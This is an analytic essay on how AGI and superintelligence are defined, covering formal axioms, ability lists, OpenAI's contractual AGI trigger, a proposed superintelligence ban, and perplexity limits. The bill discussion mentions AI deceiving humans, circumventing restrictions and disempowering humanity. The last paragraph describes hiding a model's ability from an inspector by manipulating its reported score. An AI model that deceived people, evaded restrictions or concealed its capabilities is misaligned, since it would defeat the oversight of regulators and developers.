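- **Compositionality:** a system that can do two tasks separately can usually do them combined, without an explosion in cost.
- **Robustness:** permitted changes to tasks, such as rewording, rarely lower its performance by much.
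- **Autonomy:** it can work from high-level goals.
- **Tool use:** tools improve its average performance.
- **Calibration:** its stated confidence matches its success rate.
- **Constraint adherence:** it rarely breaks the rules it has to follow.

Majumdar does not use a human comparator either. He argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, since people differ in ability, education and access to tools. One could still apply his breadth axiom to a chosen person by setting the bar for each task at that person's performance. Breadth would then mean matching the person on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks. With δ = 0, the system would have to match them on every task with nonzero weight in the distribution.

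### Whether a claim without a distribution is undefined

A system's average performance usually changes with the task distribution, so no yes-or-no property that ignores the distribution can agree with Majumdar's definition for every distribution. He concludes that strong claims of AGI that don't depend on a distribution are "not false but undefined without explicit formal indexing". He also calls AGI timelines category errors unless they specify the tasks and how to evaluate them.

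This complaint is fair when someone says only that a system "is an AGI". It is much weaker against the claim that a system matches humans on every task. As the earlier table showed, the truth of that claim doesn't depend on how the tasks are weighted, so it doesn't need a distribution over tasks.

Majumdar himself accepts that a worst-case requirement, under which a system must reach the bar on every task, is "formally well-defined". He sets it aside because he thinks it is either unattainable or empty for a broad family of tasks, citing no-free-lunch theorems. He also objects that adding a single hard task can change the verdict. These are reasons to think the requirement is too strict, but they don't show that it is meaningless.

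### What his theorems establish

According to Majumdar's theorem on relativity, a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly, with the bar set between the two levels of performance. This works for breadth, since a chess program is broad if all the tasks are chess but not if they are all translation. The proof is incomplete for the full definition, because an AGI has to satisfy all nine axioms under the favourable distribution, and doing well on one task doesn't guarantee the eight axioms other than breadth. An example of a system that satisfies all nine would fill the gap.

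The fragility theorem concerns small changes in the mix of tasks. Majumdar measures the size of a change by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of tasks. He takes a system that misses the bar on at least one task and moves a share η of the weight onto that task. Breadth then fails whenever η is greater than δ, the tolerated failure rate. He concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy breadth, but this doesn't follow, because δ is fixed and η has to exceed it.

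If a system fails a share m of the tasks, a change of size s in the task mix can raise that share to at most m + s. If the definition tolerates a failure share of δ, breadth therefore survives any change no larger than δ − m. With a tolerance of 5%, a system that fails 4% of the tasks loses breadth only if the mix changes by more than 1 percentage point, and a system that fails 1% only if it changes by more than 4 points. Arbitrarily small changes are enough only when a system is exactly at the limit. A lemma in the paper's appendix, which moves a little extra weight onto the failed tasks, has the same limitation.

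The theorem on robustness contains a similar mistake. The robustness axiom allows performance to fall by more than a set amount on a share δ of the tasks. Majumdar claims that the axiom fails if any permitted change causes such a fall on any share above zero. But suppose that δ is 5% and that rewording the tasks causes a large fall on 2% of them. Performance then holds up on 98%, and the axiom requires only 95%. The last step of the proof is valid only if δ is zero. The axiom does fail when the share of large falls exceeds δ, but that merely restates the axiom.

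Majumdar's theorem on transfer is sound, but he interprets it backwards. Under the theorem, the expected gap between a system's average score on n practice tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular practice tasks. Majumdar writes that when I is small, gains in practice can't reliably certify large gains across the distribution. But a smaller I lowers the limit on the expected gap. With 100 practice tasks, the limit is 0.2 if I = 2 and 0.02 if I = 0.02, so the practice scores are a better guide in the second case.

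### "Every distribution" means "every task"

One of Majumdar's theorems bears directly on the claim about every task. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions over those tasks equals its score on its worst task. This is because an average can't be lower than its lowest score, and a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst task reaches that score.

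Majumdar infers from this that no distribution-independent property of being an AGI can rest on average performance alone. But the theorem identifies such a property, which is averaging at least θ under every distribution. A system has this property exactly when it scores at least θ on every task. For example, the system in the earlier table never scores below 0.7, so it averages at least 0.7 under any weighting of the four tasks.

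The same reasoning works for a comparison with a human. Let d(t) be the system's lead over the human on task t:

d(t) = P(A, t, B) − P(H, t, B′).

Then

Σ p(t) d(t) ≥ 0 for every distribution p, if and only if d(t) ≥ 0 for every task t.

A system matches or exceeds humans on average under every distribution of tasks if and only if it matches or exceeds them on every task. If it is never behind on any task, it can't be behind on average. If it is behind on even one task, it is behind on average under the distribution that contains only that task.

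Ruling out distributions that consist of a single task doesn't change this. If the system is behind on one task, it is still behind overall when that task has almost all the weight and each of the others has a tiny share. Often a smaller weight is enough. In the earlier table, Ann moves ahead of the system once task 3 has more than about 79% of the weight, if the other three tasks share the rest equally.

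The result also holds for universal intelligence. For any computable environment, Leike and Hutter's construction produces a reference machine that gives that environment almost all the weight. A system therefore scores at least as high as a given human on every reference machine only if it does at least as well as that human in every computable environment.

The claim that a system is at human level "on average" for every possible mix of tasks is therefore the same as the "every task" claim, and a single task on which humans do better refutes it.

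### Standards between one average and every task

Majumdar mentions that a definition could allow only some distributions. For example, it could consider every mix in which no task has more than 40% of the weight. In the earlier table, the worst such mix for the system against Ann puts 40% on task 3, 40% on task 1 and 20% on task 4, and the system still leads by 0.06. Its smallest lead over Bo is 0.1. The system therefore beats both people under every permitted mix, even though each of them beats it on one task. It can trail by 0.05 if it is compared on each task with whichever of them is better at that task.

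A different approach is to change how the average combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a generalised mean:

M = (average of xʳ)^(1/r).

Here x stands for the score on each task, and r is a number that someone has to choose. With r = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of r penalise uneven scores more heavily, and the paper proposes reporting results for a range of values rather than one. The choice of r can change who ranks higher. With r = 1, Ann is ahead of Bo by 0.6 to 0.575. With r = −1, Bo is ahead by 0.49 to 0.43, because Ann's 0.2 on task 2 pulls her score down further.

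As r falls without limit, the generalised mean approaches the lowest score on any task, which is 0.2 for Ann, 0.3 for Bo and 0.7 for the system, so the system is far ahead of both people. Yet each person still outscores the system on at least one task. The lowest scores don't show this because the system's is on task 3, Ann's is on task 2 and Bo's is on task 1.

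## The view that a fixed list of human abilities is enough

Any mean or minimum is calculated from a list of scores. Nobody can list every task people do, but psychologists have spent about a century working out which abilities people use to do them. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. A good memory, for example, helps an actor learn a part and a taxi driver learn a city. If a short list of abilities covers everything people do with their minds, testers can measure those abilities instead of listing every task.

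*AI Evaluation* also points out that the switch leaves the task without a clear definition. There are no rules for deciding who is better at reasoning, as there are for deciding who won a game of chess, so somebody has to choose the tests that represent reasoning.

### A well-educated adult in ten areas

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. Under their definition, a system is an AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time. The theory rests on factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people, find which scores tend to rise and fall together, and treat each cluster as the sign of one ability. The theory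 has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

The definition uses ten broad areas, each worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage. Only 100% counts as AGI. The researchers scored two OpenAI models:

| Area | Something a test might ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
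| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip when only some cities have direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
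| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choosing the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Finding every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

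Within each area, the points go to narrower abilities. In auditory processing, transcribing speech is worth 4 points and having a natural voice 3, while telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm and judging music are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcription, 2 for its voice and none for the rest. Some of the weights look odd. For example, planning is worth 1 point and calculus is worth 2.

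Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they provide no official set of questions. People grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders can reach different totals, which the researchers accept. They suggest existing datasets for some tasks but usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary, not sufficient.

The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the two models in the table, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories does not show what current systems can do.

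The "well-educated adult" is a higher standard than the phrase suggests. The researchers want to test abilities that educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But they add that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than having a degree. A full score requires calculus, musical judgement and drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and probably few graduates would achieve it.

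### Percentiles of skilled adults

Another possible standard is the share of people a system outperforms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The same levels apply to narrow systems such as Deep Blue, which was Exceptional at chess.

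To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on "most cognitive tasks", including tasks such as learning a new skill. In symbols:

For most tasks t in T: P(A, t) ≥ the median of P(h, t) over adults h who have the skill t requires.

The last clause changes the comparison group from task to task. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This deals with the problem that a typical person can't translate a contract from Hungarian, because the system would be compared with people who can. It also makes "Competent" much harder to reach than it sounds, because a system at the median of translators, programmers, accountants and tax lawyers has a wider range of professional skills than any one person.

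They don't say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect a very high percentage, though "probably not" 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they also write that a critic can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These statements conflict, because if the pass mark is 95%, a system that fails three tasks out of a thousand still passes.

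Morris and colleagues also think it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general system could do. They propose a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. *Levels of AGI* supplies the percentiles but leaves the choice of tasks to others.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Three of the people who created the levels later helped to write *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

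Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen and having an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles rather than a single score. Collecting good human results is a large subject, and Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, fall short in this area.

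They describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the people in the sample. That doesn't follow if matching a person means matching them on every faculty. Suppose half the sample beats the system on memory and the other half beats it on reasoning. The system is at the median on both, yet everyone beats it at something. If the ten faculties were independent, a system at the median on each would match only about one person in a thousand on all of them (1/2¹⁰). If they were perfectly correlated, it would match half. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but not perfectly, so the true figure lies in between.

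The 99th percentile is much safer, because at most 1% of the sample beats the system on each faculty. At most 10% then beats it on at least one of the ten, so the system matches or exceeds at least 90% of the sample on all ten. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring the system to equal the best score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure.

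The framework came without scores for any real system. Its authors think existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and, at the same time, launched a public competition on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### How "every" returns when scores are combined

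Ten scores don't give a yes or a no until someone decides how to combine them. The generalised mean introduced earlier has an exponent r, and lowering r makes weak scores count for more. At r = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. Here are three imaginary systems:

| | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 10% | All ten at 80% | Nine at 100%, one at 0% |
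| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean (r = 1) | 91% | 80% | 90% |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 79% | 80% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | 53% | 80% | 0% |
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 10% | 80% | 0% |

For the first system, the arithmetic mean is 9.1/10 = 0.91, the geometric mean is 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79, and the harmonic mean is 10/(9 + 1/0.1) = 10/19 ≈ 0.53. This system is well ahead of the second on the arithmetic mean, slightly behind on the geometric mean, and far behind on the other two.

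No ability can score above 100%, so each of these means reaches 100% only when every ability does. *A Definition of AGI* reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%, so it is an "every" definition even though its score is an average. The choice of mean affects only how close to AGI an imperfect system appears to be. The researchers warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for storing memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

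In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that the ordinary average makes today's systems look closer to AGI than they are. He proposes averaging the generalised mean over all values of r from −1 to 1. The first system in the table would get about 77% this way. He applied the method to a version of Hendrycks's scores that gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58% instead of 57%. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

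The lower figures depend partly on a technical choice. GPT-5 scored zero on one area, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the same formula gives about 39%, and with a floor of one trillionth, it gives about 4%. A real improvement on the weakest area has a similarly large effect. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points and its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

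Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, and his 24% for the model is closer to those scores than 58% is. His 7% for GPT-4 is close to the 6% it scored on another test. I would not put much weight on these two matches, because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of human ability measure different things.

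The same choice comes up within each area. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but that is a weighted average that includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati recalculates it with geometric means and gets 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, and both figures again depend on the floor. Burnell and colleagues require every faculty to reach the human level, but their simplest suggestion for scoring a faculty is to add up its task scores, so a system could do badly on some tasks and still pass. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter. It scores each family of abilities by the worst result on any set of tests for that family, and a system reaches a level only if every family passes its threshold. This is close to the original "every task" claim, except that it covers a list of tests rather than every task.

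### The case for a list

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. With a fixed list of abilities, people can check such a claim. The list is finite, so the testing can end. A failure shows which ability is missing, and anyone who disagrees with an item or its weight can dispute it without rejecting the rest of the list.

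*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, credits this approach with two further strengths: it draws on a century of work on designing tests, and it specifies exactly whom the system has to match.

A short list can also cover a wide range of tasks if it includes the ability to learn. A general intelligence test for people doesn't cover tax law, for example, because an able adult can learn it. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. On this view, a system with all the basic abilities could learn specialised tasks as people do.

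### Whether human tests transfer to machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes two objections to using human tests on AI. The first is that a score gets its meaning from the people used to calibrate the test, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model doesn't belong to that group. The second is that the ability being tested may not apply to a language model, because the theory behind it describes creatures with bodies and social lives.

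People who score well on one ability tend to score well on others, and someone with full marks in mathematics can almost always remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics but 0 for storing memories. One score is evidently a weaker guide to the others in a machine than in a person.

Defenders of a list can accept all this. They can list what a system has to match without assuming that its abilities fit together as a person's do. If adults can remember an address for an afternoon and a system can't, the system falls short of them in that respect, whatever the statistics behind the test. This reply is weaker when a system passes a test. A few questions can measure a broad ability in people because researchers have checked that people who answer them correctly also do well on similar ones. Researchers would have to check whether the same is true of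 a machine.

Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the people tested have equally, because it detects abilities through differences between people. A machine might lack those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including questions that almost any adult would find trivial, such as the one about the glass bottle.

### What a passed test shows

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists expect a test to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

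The simplest threat to a test's validity is that the system has already seen the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones, while Burnell and colleagues want private tests. Both remedies help, but a system could still pass without having the whole ability.

A harder case is a system that gets the right answer in an unexpected way. Hendrycks and colleagues call strengths that cover up weaknesses "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories may instead reread a very long record of earlier conversations, and a model that misremembers facts may search for them. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality that breaks down over days or weeks of work. But Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it achieves, not how, so by that standard a workaround that always works is an ability.

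They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that this can spoil a test. For example, if a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they would require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

A model's measured abilities can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model in unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software, which let it carry forward notes it had selected, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. A list that includes "adapting to new situations" therefore needs a rule for which score counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in Hendrycks's definition, which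 doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Abilities that are not on the list

The two lists of ten treat speed and social cognition differently. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks's score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and recommend measuring it separately. A system that was too slow but otherwise matched people would therefore fail Hendrycks's standard but could pass Burnell's. Social cognition is one of Burnell's ten faculties, while Hendrycks spreads it over several areas and gives 2 points out of 100 to understanding what other people think.

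Both lists also leave out some abilities on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a catalogue of sixteen broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The catalogue includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude these because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or muscles. Burnell and colleagues include control of movement but don't cover smell or touch in detail. A perfumer needs knowledge and judgement to identify ingredients by smell, but neither list would test a machine on this.

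The usual reply is that people can add any missing abilities to the list. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. But even a list with no obvious gaps supports a claim about "every task" only if a system with all the listed abilities can combine them to do anything people can do. Burnell and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. A weakness in a listed ability is good evidence that a system will fail at some things most people can do, but full marks are weaker evidence that it can do all of them, because a task may need an ability nobody has thought to list.

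## The view that the test should be human work or another measurable trigger

Some people need to know by a certain date whether a system is AGI. A forecaster has to score predictions, a company may have to stop making payments, and a regulator has to decide whether a system is legal. They can accept a definition that misses part of what AGI means, as long as everyone can tell when a system has met it. They therefore tend to replace lists of abilities with something easier to observe, such as the work a system can take over, the money it can earn or the computation used to train it.

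### What OpenAI's charter leaves open

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work is convenient to measure because governments already collect figures on people's jobs, hours and earnings.

"Most" still needs a unit. Imagine an economy with three kinds of work, and a system that outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the rest:

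| | Number of tasks | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 60 | 300 | $50 | $15,000 |
| Care | 15 | 500 | $20 | $10,000 |
| Building and repairs | 25 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Office work's share | 60% | 30% | | 52% |

The system outperforms people at most work by number of tasks or by pay, but at less than a third of it by hours.

Pay seems closest to "economically valuable", but pay changes once machines compete for the work. Suppose the system cuts the price of what was an hour of human office work from $50 to $10, and nothing else changes. Office work is now worth $3,000 out of $17,000, or 18% of the total. The system is as good as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because it has made office work cheap. A definition can avoid this by fixing prices at a particular date, but the charter doesn't.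 The charter also leaves open whether unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, counts.

"Outperform" is ambiguous too. A system that did slightly worse work than people at a hundredth of the cost might replace most workers, but it would meet the definition only if performance includes price. "Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a system that needs a person to check every step, but the definition sets no minimum time that a system must work alone. And because "systems" is plural, a collection of narrow programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, might qualify even though none of them is general.

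This vagueness did little harm in a mission statement, but it mattered much more in a contract. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis from the future toward the present in the principles that Sam Altman, its chief executive, published in April 2026.

### AGI as a contractual trigger

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement, under which Microsoft stood for many years to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would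 achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something different. A narrow system could pass if it made enough money, for instance by selling advertising. A system that could do every job might never pass if several rivals had one like it and competition kept profits low. Checking would still have required someone to estimate future earnings and not just read the accounts, because the reported test was about the *ability* to generate profits.

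OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The panel addressed the conflict of interest but did not clarify the definition. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition had not changed.

The October agreement had a second trigger that required no judgement about human ability. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. A company can check how much computing power it uses from its own records.

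The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service | Until AGI | Ended |
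| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and Quartz (2026) concludes that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out its obligations. This is clearly true of the payments but less certain for the research methods, because the April announcement mentions neither those methods nor AGI.

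OpenAI said it made the change partly for greater predictability, and the new terms mattered within months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration that it was AGI would have gone to the panel, and the revenue share would have depended on the panel's decision. Under the April terms, the payments would continue either way, because the two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had found a date and a cap easier to work with than a definition of AGI.

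### Two forecasting questions about work

Forecasters need a trigger other than a date, because the date is what they are trying to predict. Grace and colleagues therefore asked about work. In late 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. One group got the "every task" question and another got the question about all occupations. They asked both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

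| | Every task | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 50% dates moved by 13 and 48 years in one year, so the order of the two columns is more useful than the dates for thinking about definitions.

Suppose that an occupation is simply a set of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so for any year y:

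Pr[all occupations automatable by y] ≥ Pr[every task automatable by y].

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. The combined forecasts put it decades later in both surveys, so chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

One possible explanation is that respondents don't think of an occupation as a set of tasks. A nurse has to notice what needs doing, switch between patients and take responsibility for the result. A machine could perform each procedure on request and still be unable to do the job. But noticing what needs doing is also something people do, so a complete list of tasks would include it. Respondents may also not have taken "every" literally. "Task" may have made them think of typical tasks, and "all occupations" of the hardest jobs to automate.

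On either explanation, the respondents took "every task" to mean less than it literally says, so 2047 was not really their forecast for the literal claim. Whichever wording is used, a forecast can be scored only if the question lists the tasks or jobs, sets a standard of performance for each, and names a person or body to decide whether a system has met those standards.

### A legal definition of superintelligence

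Legislators face a harder version of this problem, because people can go to prison over the answer. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. It has not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, describe two kinds of system that would count as superintelligent:

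1. A system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that people could easily modify to have them.
2. A system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first part is closer to a definition of AGI than of superintelligence, because matching humans is enough. It is also weaker than most definitions of AGI, since "a broad range" of tasks could fall far short of most tasks. The summary doesn't specify which humans the system has to match. If the standard is a typical adult, AI models already on sale in 2026 arguably qualify, because they can write, translate, program and do mathematics at least as well as most people. They are further from qualifying if the standard is the best expert in each field. The clause about easy modification makes qualifying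 easier still, because different software around a model can greatly change what it achieves, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Reporters used a stronger verb than the summary when the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". This replaces the template's ≥ with >. A system that only equalled people would be illegal under the summary's wording but not under the reporters'.

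The second part does not require comparing the system with humans, but it is very hard to test. Nobody can let a system try to disempower humanity to see whether it can, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

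A system needs only one of these traits to be illegal, so adding traits to the bill widens the ban. Adding human abilities to an "every" definition instead narrows what counts as an AGI, because a system must have all of them.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its main evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It accepts that people could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill does not qualify "automate" in the same way.

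The objection is convincing as a criticism of the wording. A court could perhaps read "automate" as covering only systems that take over the whole research process, which would exclude models that still need people to direct them. But the sponsors' description of current models makes that reading harder to defend, and the reading wouldn't address the trait of deceiving humans.

Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced models, and that it also pauses advanced development. But the pause ends once the new department has set its rules, while the ban on precursor traits covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying a system, even inside a company. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical programs would probably remain legal, but a general model that helps medical researchers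 might not if it could also automate AI research.

The penalties make the uncertainty more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer would need to know before training a model whether the result would be legal, but many abilities show up only when someone tests the finished model.

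In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would leave fewer traits in dispute, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the term appears only once in the September bill, without a definition.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, has a trigger that developers can check in advance. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. The threshold measures computation rather than ability, so if better methods produced the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵ and fall below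 it. The bill allows for this by letting the energy secretary propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Its separate definition of artificial superintelligence refers to "superhuman cognitive performance", so it also depends on a comparison with humans.

### Perplexity as a limit

A rule could also set limits on a score that the finished model gets, such as its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. A language model works through a text one piece at a time (a piece, or token, is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

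Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each piece of a text. Suppose a model gives the next four pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every piece with certainty would score 1.

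Perplexity has some of the qualities a regulator would want. It is a single number that developers routinely calculate during training, and using it doesn't require agreement on a list of human tasks. Models that predict text better have also generally been better at other tasks.

Perplexities from different companies may not be comparable, because perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If one model divides the passage into 25 pieces and the other into 50, their perplexities are 2⁴ = 16 and 2² = 4, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could make their results comparable by using the same text and averaging over characters instead of pieces.

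If the rule is meant to limit how far AI exceeds *human* ability, a bigger difficulty is that people are bad at next-token prediction. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model released in 2020. Models were therefore superhuman by this measure years before they could do most office work. Regulators could not base the limits on human performance, so they would have to compare models with one another and judge how dangerous each improvement might be.

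A developer could also manipulate the score to make a model look much weaker. Suppose a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Its developer adds a step that lowers this probability to 1/4 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of wrong pieces. The perplexity doubles to 4, but the correct piece is still the most likely one, so if the model always picks the most likely piece, it writes the same text as before. An inspector who saw only the reported score could not detect this trick, though full access to the model could reveal it.

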